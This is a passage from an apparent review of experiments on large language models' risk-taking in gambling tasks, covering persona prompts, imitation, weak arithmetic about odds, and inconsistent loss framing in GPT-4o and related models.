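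*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 played a slot machine as either a poor person with $50 or a rich person with $10,000. It played an average of 37 out of a possible 50 rounds as the poor person and about one as the rich person. But the prompt told the poor player to take calculated risks and the rich player to preserve wealth, so the model was at least partly following instructions. The poor player's estimate of the risk also hardly changed from round to round, which makes it less likely that it kept playing because of growing losses.

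Lee and colleagues tested imitation by adding to the prompt an example of a player who kept raising the stakes. This increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons, and they concluded that imitation explains little of the gap between free and fixed stakes. However, the test covers only imitation of the prompt, and one more example may have little effect on a model that has already learned from many gambling stories.

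The evidence of poor arithmetic is clearer, at least in weaker models. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, GPT-4o mini took 54% of the gambles that were worse than the sure amount and 57% of those that were equally good. Even a risk-seeking model should gamble much less often when the odds get worse, so the odds seem to have had little effect on GPT-4o mini's choices.

The evidence is weakest for a stable preference about losses. GPT-4o took much more risk in the loss version of Payne's championship story than in the gain version, but less in the loss version of the career story. A single value function is hard to reconcile with both results. In these experiments, reasoning models most consistently preferred the option with the higher average payoff, at least when the choice consisted of plain amounts and odds. A model with that preference would refuse the $40 bet whether it had started with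 $60 or $100.
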